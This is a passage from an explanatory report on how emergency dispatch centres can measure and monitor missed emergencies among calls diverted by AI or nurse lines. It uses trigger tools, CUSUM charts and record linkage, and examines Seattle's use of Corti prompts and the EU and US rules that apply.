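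The last of the six patients reached hospital 73 hours after the call. Spangler and colleagues suggest reviewing patients admitted within three days, but six cases are a weak basis for choosing a window. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* covers 972,221 calls about children in England. Hospitals admitted 42,204 of the children through an emergency department visit within 48 hours, and another 28,436 within seven days by some other route or at a later visit. A review trigger limited to the first group would have missed 40% of these admissions, although some of them may have been unrelated to the call.

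### The 2024 ambulance trigger tool

*Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents* (Packendorff, Magnusson and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader tool built for Swedish ambulance services. The researchers started with more than 30 triggers from existing lists, and an expert panel reduced these to 18 in three rounds. Between rounds, nurses at three services applied the tool to 25 randomly chosen records a month from each service and passed the more worrying cases to a doctor.

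Among 891 records, the reviewers found 364 near misses (such as poor documentation), 33 incidents that affected the patient without causing harm, and two that caused harm. The table shows the yield of several triggers, and one record could set off more than one.

| Trigger | Times found | Near misses | Incidents without harm | Harmful incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew departed from treatment guidelines | 271 | 238 | 24 | 1 |
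| Crew left the patient at the scene | 185 | 102 | 5 | 1 |
| Patient returned within 72 hours | 28 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Urgent ambulance took over 20 minutes | 26 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Hospital doctor's assessment differed from the crew's | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A return within 72 hours was a far more selective trigger for review than leaving the patient at the scene. But there were two harmful incidents in 891 records, so a service that reviewed 25 records a month would find one incident about every 18 months. Each review is short, though. Nurses took a median of five minutes per record in a pilot test.

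Two nurses checked the same 90 records for 22 triggers, and the abstract describes their agreement as good. They agreed on 95% of the checks, but mainly because most triggers were absent from most records. When at least one nurse marked a trigger, both marked it only 36% of the time, and this fell to 22% when they repeated the exercise.

An emergency centre couldn't adopt this tool unchanged. The panel removed triggers about dispatchers' actions because it considered them outside the scope of an ambulance record. Callers who got no ambulance also have no ambulance record to review. The tool covers only adults, though the same team described a version for children in *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*.

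### Why the re-contact rate is a weak measure

Re-contact means a further call or hospital visit by the same patient soon after diversion. Ambulance services often publish the re-contact rate as a safety measure because they can calculate it from their own records. *An analysis of ambulance re-contacts after non-conveyance* (de Loor, Verheij and colleagues, 2025) examined what this rate measures. In 2022, crews in one Dutch region left patients at the scene after 13,879 ambulance runs. In 585 cases (4.2%), the patient had another ambulance contact within 72 hours. Pairs of assessors read the records and identified a reason for the re-contact in 547 of these cases.

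| Reason for the re-contact | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The illness got worse, came back or led to a related problem | 267 | 48.8% |
| The patient was worried, had refused care, or had a psychiatric or drug problem, for example | 130 | 23.8% |
| Another professional saw the same complaint and asked for an ambulance | 87 | 15.9% |
| The first crew made a wrong diagnosis | 11 | 2.0% |
| The first crew made an error in treatment | 8 | 1.5% |
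| The new problem was unrelated | 44 | 8.0% |

Only 19 of the re-contacts followed a wrong diagnosis or treatment error, or 0.14% of all runs. Three patients died. de Loor and colleagues conclude that the crews' decisions were safe. That may be true, but they didn't follow patients into hospital, so they can't show who was right in the 87 cases where another professional disagreed with the crew. Even counting all of those as errors would raise the rate only to 0.76%, so the raw figure of 4.2% is far too high.

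The raw re-contact rate can also move in the wrong direction. A centre that urges callers to ring back if they feel worse will probably have more re-contacts and fewer deaths. A rate based only on repeat ambulance calls falls when callers give up on the centre and drive to hospital, because it counts them as successes. *EMS non-conveyance*, a Finnish study of patients whom crews had left at the scene, tracked repeat ambulance contacts and also used national registers to find unscheduled visits to emergency departments and primary care.

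Even a second call about a different problem is hard to interpret. In *An analysis of characteristics and associated factors for re-contacts after EMS non-conveyance*, another Dutch study, the medical specialty recorded at the second contact differed from the first in 31% of 661 cases. Some of those patients had a new problem, but the first crew may have misjudged the original problem in others.

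The Dutch and Finnish crews could also examine these patients in person, but most callers diverted by phone are not examined. At a British ambulance service, 17.5% of 14,349 callers who got only telephone advice made contact again within 24 hours, according to *The acceptability and safety of video triage for ambulance service patients*, while the 24-hour figure in the first Dutch study was 2.8%. The services and patients differ too much for a direct comparison, but a centre that diverts calls by phone shouldn't use a rate from crews' visits as its benchmark.

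### Estimating the misses that nobody found

A centre with two separate ways of finding misses can use the overlap between them to estimate how many it hasn't found. Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. With $n_1$ misses from one channel, $n_2$ from another and $m$ in both, the estimate is

$$N=\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the centre finds 20 missed emergencies by linking call records to hospital records. Staff and families report 10, including 5 of those 20, so they reported a quarter of the misses found through linkage. If they also reported a quarter of all misses, there were 40 in total. The centre knows about 25 of them (20 + 10 − 5), so 15 remain undetected.

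This reasoning only works if the two channels are independent, and they rarely are. A patient who ends up in intensive care is easy to find in hospital records, and their relatives are also more likely to complain. If 8 of the 10 reported cases were also in the hospital records, the estimate would fall to 25, leaving only 3 unseen. The centre would seem to have found nearly all the missed emergencies because both channels had found the same conspicuous cases.

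Some missed emergencies may never appear in either channel. Suppose another 60 patients stayed at home with an undiagnosed emergency and never complained. The counts would still be 20, 10 and 5, and the estimate would still be 40, but the true number would be 100.

The Dutch hospital data show how low such an estimate can be. Staff reported 10 of the adverse events, patients reported 9, and one event was reported by both. The formula gives 90 events, but the record review found 498. The estimate is extremely imprecise because the overlap is only one event, but staff and patients probably also tended to notice the same kind of event, which would lower the estimate.

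Failed matching causes the opposite error. If the centre failed to match two of the five shared cases, it would calculate an overlap of 3 and a total of 67. The small counts add more uncertainty. Even if the channels were independent, counts of 20, 10 and 5 would be compatible with anything from about 27 to 100 misses. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning that the centre's list is incomplete. To estimate the rate, a centre needs to trace a random sample of diverted callers and apply the correction for unchecked callers.

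### A control chart for rare errors

A centre also needs to know quickly if its system gets worse. Monthly rates are a poor guide when misses are rare, since going from one miss to three may be chance. Manufacturers developed a better tool, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, which surgeons now use to monitor complications. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the formula for outcomes that either happen or don't. Applied to diverted calls, it is

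$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+w_t)$$

$$w_t=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} & \text{if diversion } t \text{ was a miss}\\[2ex]\ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{if it was safe}\end{cases}$$

The score $S$ starts at zero and changes with each diverted call whose outcome the centre knows. The centre chooses $p_0$, the share of missed emergencies it will tolerate among diverted calls, and $p_1$, the share that should set off an alarm. If $p_0$ is 0.5% and $p_1$ is 1%, each miss adds ln(0.01/0.005) ≈ 0.693 to the score, and each safe diversion adds ln(0.99/0.995) ≈ −0.005.

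It therefore takes about 138 safe diversions to cancel one miss. At the tolerated rate, there are 199 safe diversions for every miss, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At the alarm rate, there are only 99, so the score climbs. The score never goes below zero, so a long run of safe diversions can't offset later misses. As *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains, this lets the chart pick up a decline quickly even after a long run of good results.

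The alarm goes off when the score passes a limit. A low limit detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms, as these calculations for the two rates show:

| Limit | Average diversions before a false alarm, if the true rate is 0.5% | Average diversions before an alarm, if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,100 | 710 |
| 3 | 14,000 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 43,000 | 1,700 |

If the score starts at zero and the limit is 3, five misses within about 90 diversions would set off the alarm. If the misses are more spread out, it would take more of them.

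The chart tracks the false omission rate, so it does not show an increase in missed emergencies that comes only from diverting more calls. The centre should plot the number of diverted calls next to it.

Cordier and colleagues also describe a version of the chart that adjusts for each patient's risk, so that a surgeon who takes on harder cases doesn't look worse. But if the AI began to divert sicker callers, the expected number of misses would rise along with the real number, and the adjusted chart would show nothing wrong. A centre that uses the adjusted chart should keep the unadjusted one too.

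### Outcomes that arrive late

The chart works only once the centre knows what happened after each call, which takes time. In the Swedish study, 68% of the emergency department visits came within a day of the call, but the rest were spread over the week. If the centre records every diversion as safe until it learns otherwise, the score will be too low for the most recent calls, which matter most after a change. The simplest solution is to wait seven days before adding a diversion to the chart. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* describes a more complex version that uses each patient's follow-up as it accumulates.

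A dispatch centre could get a faster but indirect signal of missed emergencies by tracking the daily share of calls that its AI diverts. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applied a CUSUM chart to the share of scans that an AI tool for detecting breast cancer called negative, which can be measured without knowing who had cancer. The chart detected a large simulated shift within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. For a dispatch centre, a sudden jump in the share of diverted calls would be a good reason to listen to recordings. But the share could stay the same if the system began to divert more strokes and fewer non-urgent calls.

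### Updates and changing callers

A system that passed its tests can perform worse after deployment, even if no one modifies it, because the mix of callers changes. A flu season brings more serious infections, and a new phone menu may send people with emergencies to the non-emergency line. According to Healthcare Dive, the US regulator, the FDA, also lists changes in user behaviour, workflow and clinical guidelines as possible causes of worse performance in medical AI. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after launch.

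Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately for changes in the data and changes in performance. The right response to an alarm depends on which has changed. Suppose a system catches 90% of emergencies and correctly diverts 80% of other calls. If emergencies rise from 2% to 4% of calls for a season, the share of diverted calls that are missed emergencies doubles from about 0.25% to 0.5%, although the system is as accurate as before. Replacing the software wouldn't help, but the centre still has to act because twice as many people are being wrongly turned away. It could divert fewer calls until the season ends.

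Software updates are easier to check because the centre can run both versions on the same calls. Suppose the old and new versions process 10,000 calls and disagree on 150. Both versions miss the same emergencies among the calls they agree on, so the centre has to trace only the other 150 to find out which version misses more. This works only if the supplier announces its updates, including those to speech recognition, and lets the centre keep the old version for a while. The centre should also start a new chart with each version, so that the old version's score doesn't delay or trigger an alarm about the new one.

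### Learning from unseen misses

Developers often retrain a model on recent data when its performance slips, as the MADLAD researchers did in Sweden. With a diversion system, any emergency that the AI diverted without anyone finding out enters the new training set as a safe diversion.

Suppose 1,000 callers report feeling weak, and 50 of them have an emergency. The AI transfers 30 of the 50 to a dispatcher and diverts the other 20, and the centre later discovers 2 of those. The records now show 32 emergencies, or 3.2% of callers, when the true share is 5%. If the system diverts any type of call with an estimated risk below 4%, a version retrained on these records will divert all callers who report weakness. The centre will then discover perhaps 5 of the next 50 emergencies, and the recorded risk will fall to 0.5%. Retraining again will lower the model's risk estimate further, because the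 system's own diversions have kept most of the emergencies out of the records.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows, in experiments with images and text, that retraining a model on data shaped by its own outputs can make it more useful but also amplify its biases. The amplification stays limited when the model's outputs keep roughly the same proportions as its training data. For emergency calls, one remedy is to train on diverted calls only if someone has checked their outcomes, and to weight each by the inverse of its chance of being checked. A centre could also take a small random share of the calls the AI would have diverted and send them to a dispatcher. The dispatcher could then catch emergencies the AI would have missed, and the centre would learn what they were.

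### A monitoring routine

A centre can combine these methods, using triggers to find individual cases and a random audit to measure the rate.

| When | What the centre does |
|---|---|
| Every call | Stores the recording, transcript, decision and software version, with the patient's name, date of birth and a phone number |
| Every day | Listens to diverted calls that led to another call, a nurse's request for an ambulance, a staff report or a complaint |
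| Every week | Reviews diverted patients who were admitted to hospital or died within seven days of the call |
| Every month | Traces 200 diverted callers chosen at random, whether or not a trigger flagged them, and adds their outcomes to the CUSUM chart |
| Every three months | Compares the channels to estimate unseen misses, and checks the results for each group of callers |
| Every update | Runs the old and new versions on the same calls and traces the callers on whom they disagree |

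Only the random sample belongs on the chart. If the centre added cases found through triggers, the score would rise whenever staff searched harder.

At a miss rate of 0.5%, 200 checks a month would find about one miss a month. After a year, 12 misses among 2,400 callers would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.9%. That is precise enough for an annual report, but with a limit of 3, the chart would take about six months on average to detect a doubling of the rate. During those six months, a centre that diverts 3,000 calls a month would miss about 90 extra emergencies. With 500 checks a month, detection would take about ten weeks, and the centre would miss about 36 extra emergencies. A lower limit would also speed up detection but would cause more false alarms.

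Reviewers in the two Swedish trigger tool studies and the main Dutch re-contact study worked for the services whose decisions they were judging, so a centre should have outsiders review some of the cases. It should also agree with them beforehand on what happens after an alarm. A sensible rule is to send the affected types of call to dispatchers straight away, then work out whether the software, the callers or the hospital records have changed.

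## Seattle's AI prompts and the duty to record missed emergencies

The Seattle Fire Department has used AI to prompt its dispatchers during live medical calls since December 2023. The software comes from Corti, whose earlier model made little or no difference to the recognition of cardiac arrests in the Copenhagen trial. Seattle's software processes every 911 medical call and displays a message when a caller seems suitable for a nurse line. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reported that the department had not told callers about the AI or put it through a public review. An assistant fire chief said the department had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes.

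### A nurse line without time limits

The nurse line opened in February 2022, before the prompts. The Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected at the time to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to nurses, who could advise self-care, arrange a video visit with a doctor or send the patient to a clinic or hospital. Beekman reports in *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle’s 911 call triage under scrutiny* that the city received 44% more low-level medical calls in 2021 than in 2017. The parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line from a call centre outside Dallas.

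Dispatchers transferred about 8,000 calls to the nurse line in 2025. The line keeps a minority of callers out of hospital. In 2024, nurses sent 59% of callers to emergency departments by ambulance and another 14% by ride-share car, according to AMR.

Before the nurse line, AMR's ambulances had to arrive within 11½ minutes for more urgent calls and within an hour for less urgent ones, at least 90% of the time. AMR was short of staff after the pandemic, and the city charged it almost $1.4 million in penalties for delays in 2021. A 2022 contract amendment exempted ambulances ordered by nurses from any time standard. AMR also leaves those waits out of its monthly reports to the fire department. Nurses ordered more than 4,600 of these ambulances in 2025.

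The city council never formally reviewed the amendment. According to Beekman in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*, Lisa Herbold, who chaired the council's public safety committee at the time, would have objected to the end of tracking if she had known about it. In September 2025, the city signed a new five-year contract that keeps the exemption.

The exemption makes under-triage more dangerous. Previously, an ambulance was due within an hour even if a dispatcher wrongly rated the patient as low-level. Now the same patient, once transferred to the nurse line, could wait all night without AMR breaking its contract, and the city would have no record of the wait.

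### What the prompts changed

Corti and the department signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019. At first, the department used the AI only to check the quality of completed calls. This was sensible because, according to Corti's *Seattle's Emergency Services*, staff had been able to review only 0.25% of calls reliably. The company also reports that changes to the protocol questions cut the length of stroke calls by 13%, but it gives no figures for missed strokes.

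The live prompts came later and concern only the nurse line. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the council that the software can respond to a caller's words, pace and tone. Dispatchers who ignore a prompt face no penalty.

In a 2024 news release, Corti credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line. A department spokesperson corrected this to 32% in May 2026. Both figures measure the volume of transfers, not missed emergencies.

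Without the missing outcomes, the number of emergencies among Seattle's extra transfers can only be estimated roughly. If the 8,000 transfers in 2025 include the whole 32% increase, about 1,940 of them were extra. In the Dallas-area study that Heartland used, 0.062% of patients with divertible codes had a critical illness. At that rate, about one of Seattle's extra callers a year would be critically ill. In Melbourne, phone staff requested a lights-and-siren response in about 1.8% of the low-urgency cases they assessed, which would mean about 35 a year in Seattle. The true number could be outside this range, since dispatchers might not have transferred the extra callers without a prompt. Some of the increase may also be unrelated to the AI.

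The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, had hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent in how often they used the nurse line. He told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened, but he considered the system validated and said the next step was to use it for higher-acuity calls. The department would need much better evidence for that, because more of those callers have emergencies, so the same miss rate would leave more people without help.

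### The case for the system and against it

The department mainly argues that ambulances are scarce. Scoggins told the council that crews are limited and call volume is rising rapidly, according to KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026). AMR says it no longer incurs penalties on the calls that still have a time standard, and credits the nurse line and better recruiting. Patients with more serious problems may therefore be getting help sooner. However, AMR can now also meet the standard for those patients by letting patients whose calls are exempt wait longer.

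The department and Corti also stress that dispatchers make every decision. This is a safeguard, but nobody has published how often Seattle's dispatchers reject a wrong prompt. Corti's spokesperson also said the increase in transfers was in line with the department's protocols.

AMR says nurses rarely send callers back to the fire department. Counting only those returned calls could understate how many emergencies dispatchers transfer, because nurses may miss some or order an ambulance themselves instead of returning the call. Seattle should at least publish its count of returned calls, as CONFIRE does in California.

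Critics mostly object to how the city introduced and oversees the AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that anyone wrongly routed out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. Jevan Hutson, who directs a law clinic there, said he could not see how the software had escaped review under the city's surveillance ordinance. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the same university, said it was not clear whether the AI was good or bad, which is a reasonable conclusion from the public evidence.

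Critics also worry about bias. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI, argues that the system needs testing on every variety of language its callers use. The tests should cover tone and pace as well as words, since the software can respond to all three.

In a 2019 memo, long before the live prompts began, a city technology officer raised similar concerns. The officer warned the department that AI could worsen bias by race and gender, and recommended that it plan to share details with the public, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The department apparently did little to follow the recommendations. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that the memo covered accents and disabilities, and that experts now want the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete.

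### Pamela Hogan's death

Seattle's best-known case is evidence about the nurse line, not the AI, because it happened about 20 months before the live prompts began. Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 at 4.18 pm on 8 April 2022 with severe knee pain that day, after being stuck in bed all day. A dispatcher transferred her to a nurse, who ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours.

Hogan called 911 four more times that day. On one call she said she had congestive heart failure and asked whether that would move her up the queue, but the dispatcher did not reassess her. At 2.29 am, an AMR dispatcher left a voicemail saying an ambulance was on its way. The crew left without finding her, and her body lay in her bedroom for weeks before anyone discovered it.

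The medical examiner's office dated her death to 9 April and gave the cause as probable heart disease. Phone records show calls from her phone on 10 April, which suggest she was still alive then. Nobody has established that the wait caused her death. The city and AMR denied her estate's allegations before AMR settled the lawsuit in 2026.

*Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an entry labelled "AI generated" in the OECD's AI incident monitor, states that the use of AI since December 2023 contributed to delayed responses and at least one lawsuit over a death. The link to the lawsuit is wrong, because Hogan's case predates December 2023. Corti had supplied the department with call-taking software by 2022, but the department says it then used the AI only on completed calls. Someone counting AI-related deaths from the database would wrongly include this one.

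The case also shows that the usual checks can fail to detect a missed emergency. Hogan never reached a hospital, so a search of admissions would not have found her. A standard based on deaths within 30 days would count her call as a missed emergency, whichever date of death is used. A review of whether her death was avoidable might reach no conclusion.

The Seattle patient's repeat calls were the clearest warning during her 10-hour wait for an ambulance. In Fort Worth, Texas, repeated calls or unexpected ambulance delays automatically triggered an upgrade, which could mean another nurse assessment or a paramedic visit, according to Beekman in *Seattle patient’s 10-hour wait for ambulance raises concerns about 911 triage systems*. The fire department said Seattle's system has no such automatic triggers.

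### The council hearing

The council's public safety committee questioned fire officials about the nurse line and the AI in September 2026. Scoggins said tracking transferred calls was up to AMR, because they "are now out of our system", FireRescue1 reported. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances and consider setting time standards for them.

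AMR would have to agree to any change before the current contract ends. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked. AMR already works under stricter terms in Vancouver, Washington, where the city tracks the waits for ambulances ordered by nurses and can penalise the company for delays. In Washington, DC, nurses send patients who need an ambulance back to 911, so the usual response standards apply. Neither arrangement measures missed emergencies directly, but both record how long patients waited.

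Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI's effectiveness, but did not immediately give details. How well the evaluation tests safety will depend on whether the researchers follow up with callers and can hide the prompts in a random half of calls. Comparing calls from before and after December 2023 would be easier, but other changes over the same period could affect the result.

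The city has assessed a different Corti product in much more detail. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a trial of software that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews must check the transcript, and patients can refuse to have the software used. The assessment does not cover the 911 prompts.

### The data needed for a miss rate

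Seattle could probably calculate a miss rate, but it would need records from several organisations. The table shows where each record is likely to be.

| Data needed | Likely holder |
|---|---|
| Every medical call, the dispatcher's decision and the patient's details | Fire department |
| Every prompt, the dispatcher's response and the software version | Fire department or Corti |
| The nurse's assessment and recommended time limit | AMR or its parent company |
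| Waits for nurse-ordered ambulances | AMR |
| What crews found | Medical records system used by the fire department, AMR and hospitals |
| Hospital diagnosis, treatment and admission | Hospitals |
| Deaths | State death records and the county medical examiner |
| Outcomes of callers whom no crew or hospital saw | Nobody, until someone traces them |

The nurse line's high rate of hospital referrals would make this easier. If the 2024 percentages also apply to the 8,000 transfers in 2025, nurses sent about 5,800 callers to emergency departments. Crews or hospital staff should have examined most of them, although Hogan's case shows that ordering an ambulance does not guarantee an examination. The department would then have to trace a random sample of the remaining 2,200 or so.

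Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records show 30 emergencies among the 5,800. The department traces 400 of the other 2,200 and finds two more, which suggests 11 in that group and 41 missed emergencies in total. If crews found another 4,000 emergencies among the calls that dispatchers did not transfer, the miss rate would be about 1% (41 of 4,041) and the false omission rate about 0.5% (41 of 8,000).

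This calculation would count every transferred emergency as a miss, even if the nurse quickly recognised it. The department should also report how many of the 41 patients got an ambulance and how long they waited. The prompt records would show how many of the 41 transfers came after an AI prompt.

Privacy rules complicate the work but should not prevent it. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, generally lets two providers share a patient's records for quality assessment if both have treated that patient. The city would still need agreements with AMR and the hospitals, and a secure way to match their records.

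### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the EU, a tool like Seattle's would normally count as high-risk. Annex III of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or to set their priorities, as well as systems that triage emergency patients. The Act doesn't protect callers in Seattle, even though Corti is Danish, because it covers systems supplied or used in the EU.

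The supplier of a high-risk system must design it to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions must state that level and the measures used. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups. The Act sets no maximum miss rate and does not require suppliers to measure accuracy by miss rate, so a centre should insist on the underlying counts.

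After launch, the supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The centre using the system must monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the automatic logs that the centre controls for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. People must be told when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, so callers in Seattle would have had to be told if the city were in the EU.

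A serious incident includes a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health. Suppliers generally have to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as they establish a likely link with the AI, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. A centre that identifies a serious incident must inform the supplier. But the deadlines start only when someone learns of the harm, so a centre that never follows up diverted callers may have nothing to report.

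The Act originally applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments negotiated in 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. European centres therefore have until then to build the necessary record links.

The EU AI Act is less clear about voice agents on non-emergency lines, since Annex III refers to emergency calls. A supplier might also claim an exemption for AI that performs a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The exemption would be hard to justify for an agent that determines whether a caller with a possible stroke reaches a dispatcher.

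### Rules in the United States

No general federal rule requires American 911 centres to publish a miss rate. Medical device law may cover some of their tools, but it excludes certain software that advises health care professionals if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software.

It is uncertain whether Seattle's prompts meet those conditions. A dispatcher may not count as a health care professional, and dispatchers have little time during a call to check the reasons for a prompt. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated time-critical decisions as a reason not to apply the exclusion, but it revised that guidance in January 2026. The department could also argue that choosing between an ambulance and a nurse line is not diagnosis or treatment, in which case the software might not be a medical device. A voice agent that assesses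 symptoms could not qualify for the exclusion for professionals, because it talks directly to the caller.

If a tool is a medical device, its manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. Ambulance providers have 10 working days to report deaths linked to devices they use. As in Europe, someone first has to discover the harm and suspect that the software contributed to it.

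The professional bodies' standards mostly cover process. NENA and APCO, the main American associations for 911 staff, published a joint quality standard in 2015 that recommends reviewing at least 2% of calls. That is eight times the share Seattle could reliably review before it used Corti's software. Such reviews can show whether dispatchers asked the right questions, but not what happened to the patients.

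Conrad Fivaz, medical director of the nurse-line company Priority Solutions, told Beekman that the company works only with 911 agencies that employ their own nurses, connect their computer systems and hold accreditation from the International Academy of Emergency Dispatch. Fivaz said Seattle doesn't meet those conditions.

State laws leave similar gaps. Washington requires hospitals and some other medical facilities, but not 911 centres, to report certain serious adverse events. Texas requires its government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. That rule would cover a voice agent, but the disclosure would not show how many emergencies the agent missed.

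Seattle could also use its surveillance ordinance, which is meant to give the council and the public more information when the city acquires surveillance technology, according to Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026). The city's privacy office received 105 requests for privacy reviews in that quarter, so a review of the prompts would not be unusual. A review could make the department explain the system publicly, but an annual count of missed emergencies would need a separate requirement.

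The city could write a requirement to record missed emergencies into its contracts. AMR would supply waiting times and nurses' assessments, Corti would keep a record of every prompt, and the fire department would publish the results. The city pays Corti about $260,000 a year, but fire officials could not describe their current contracts with the company to Beekman.
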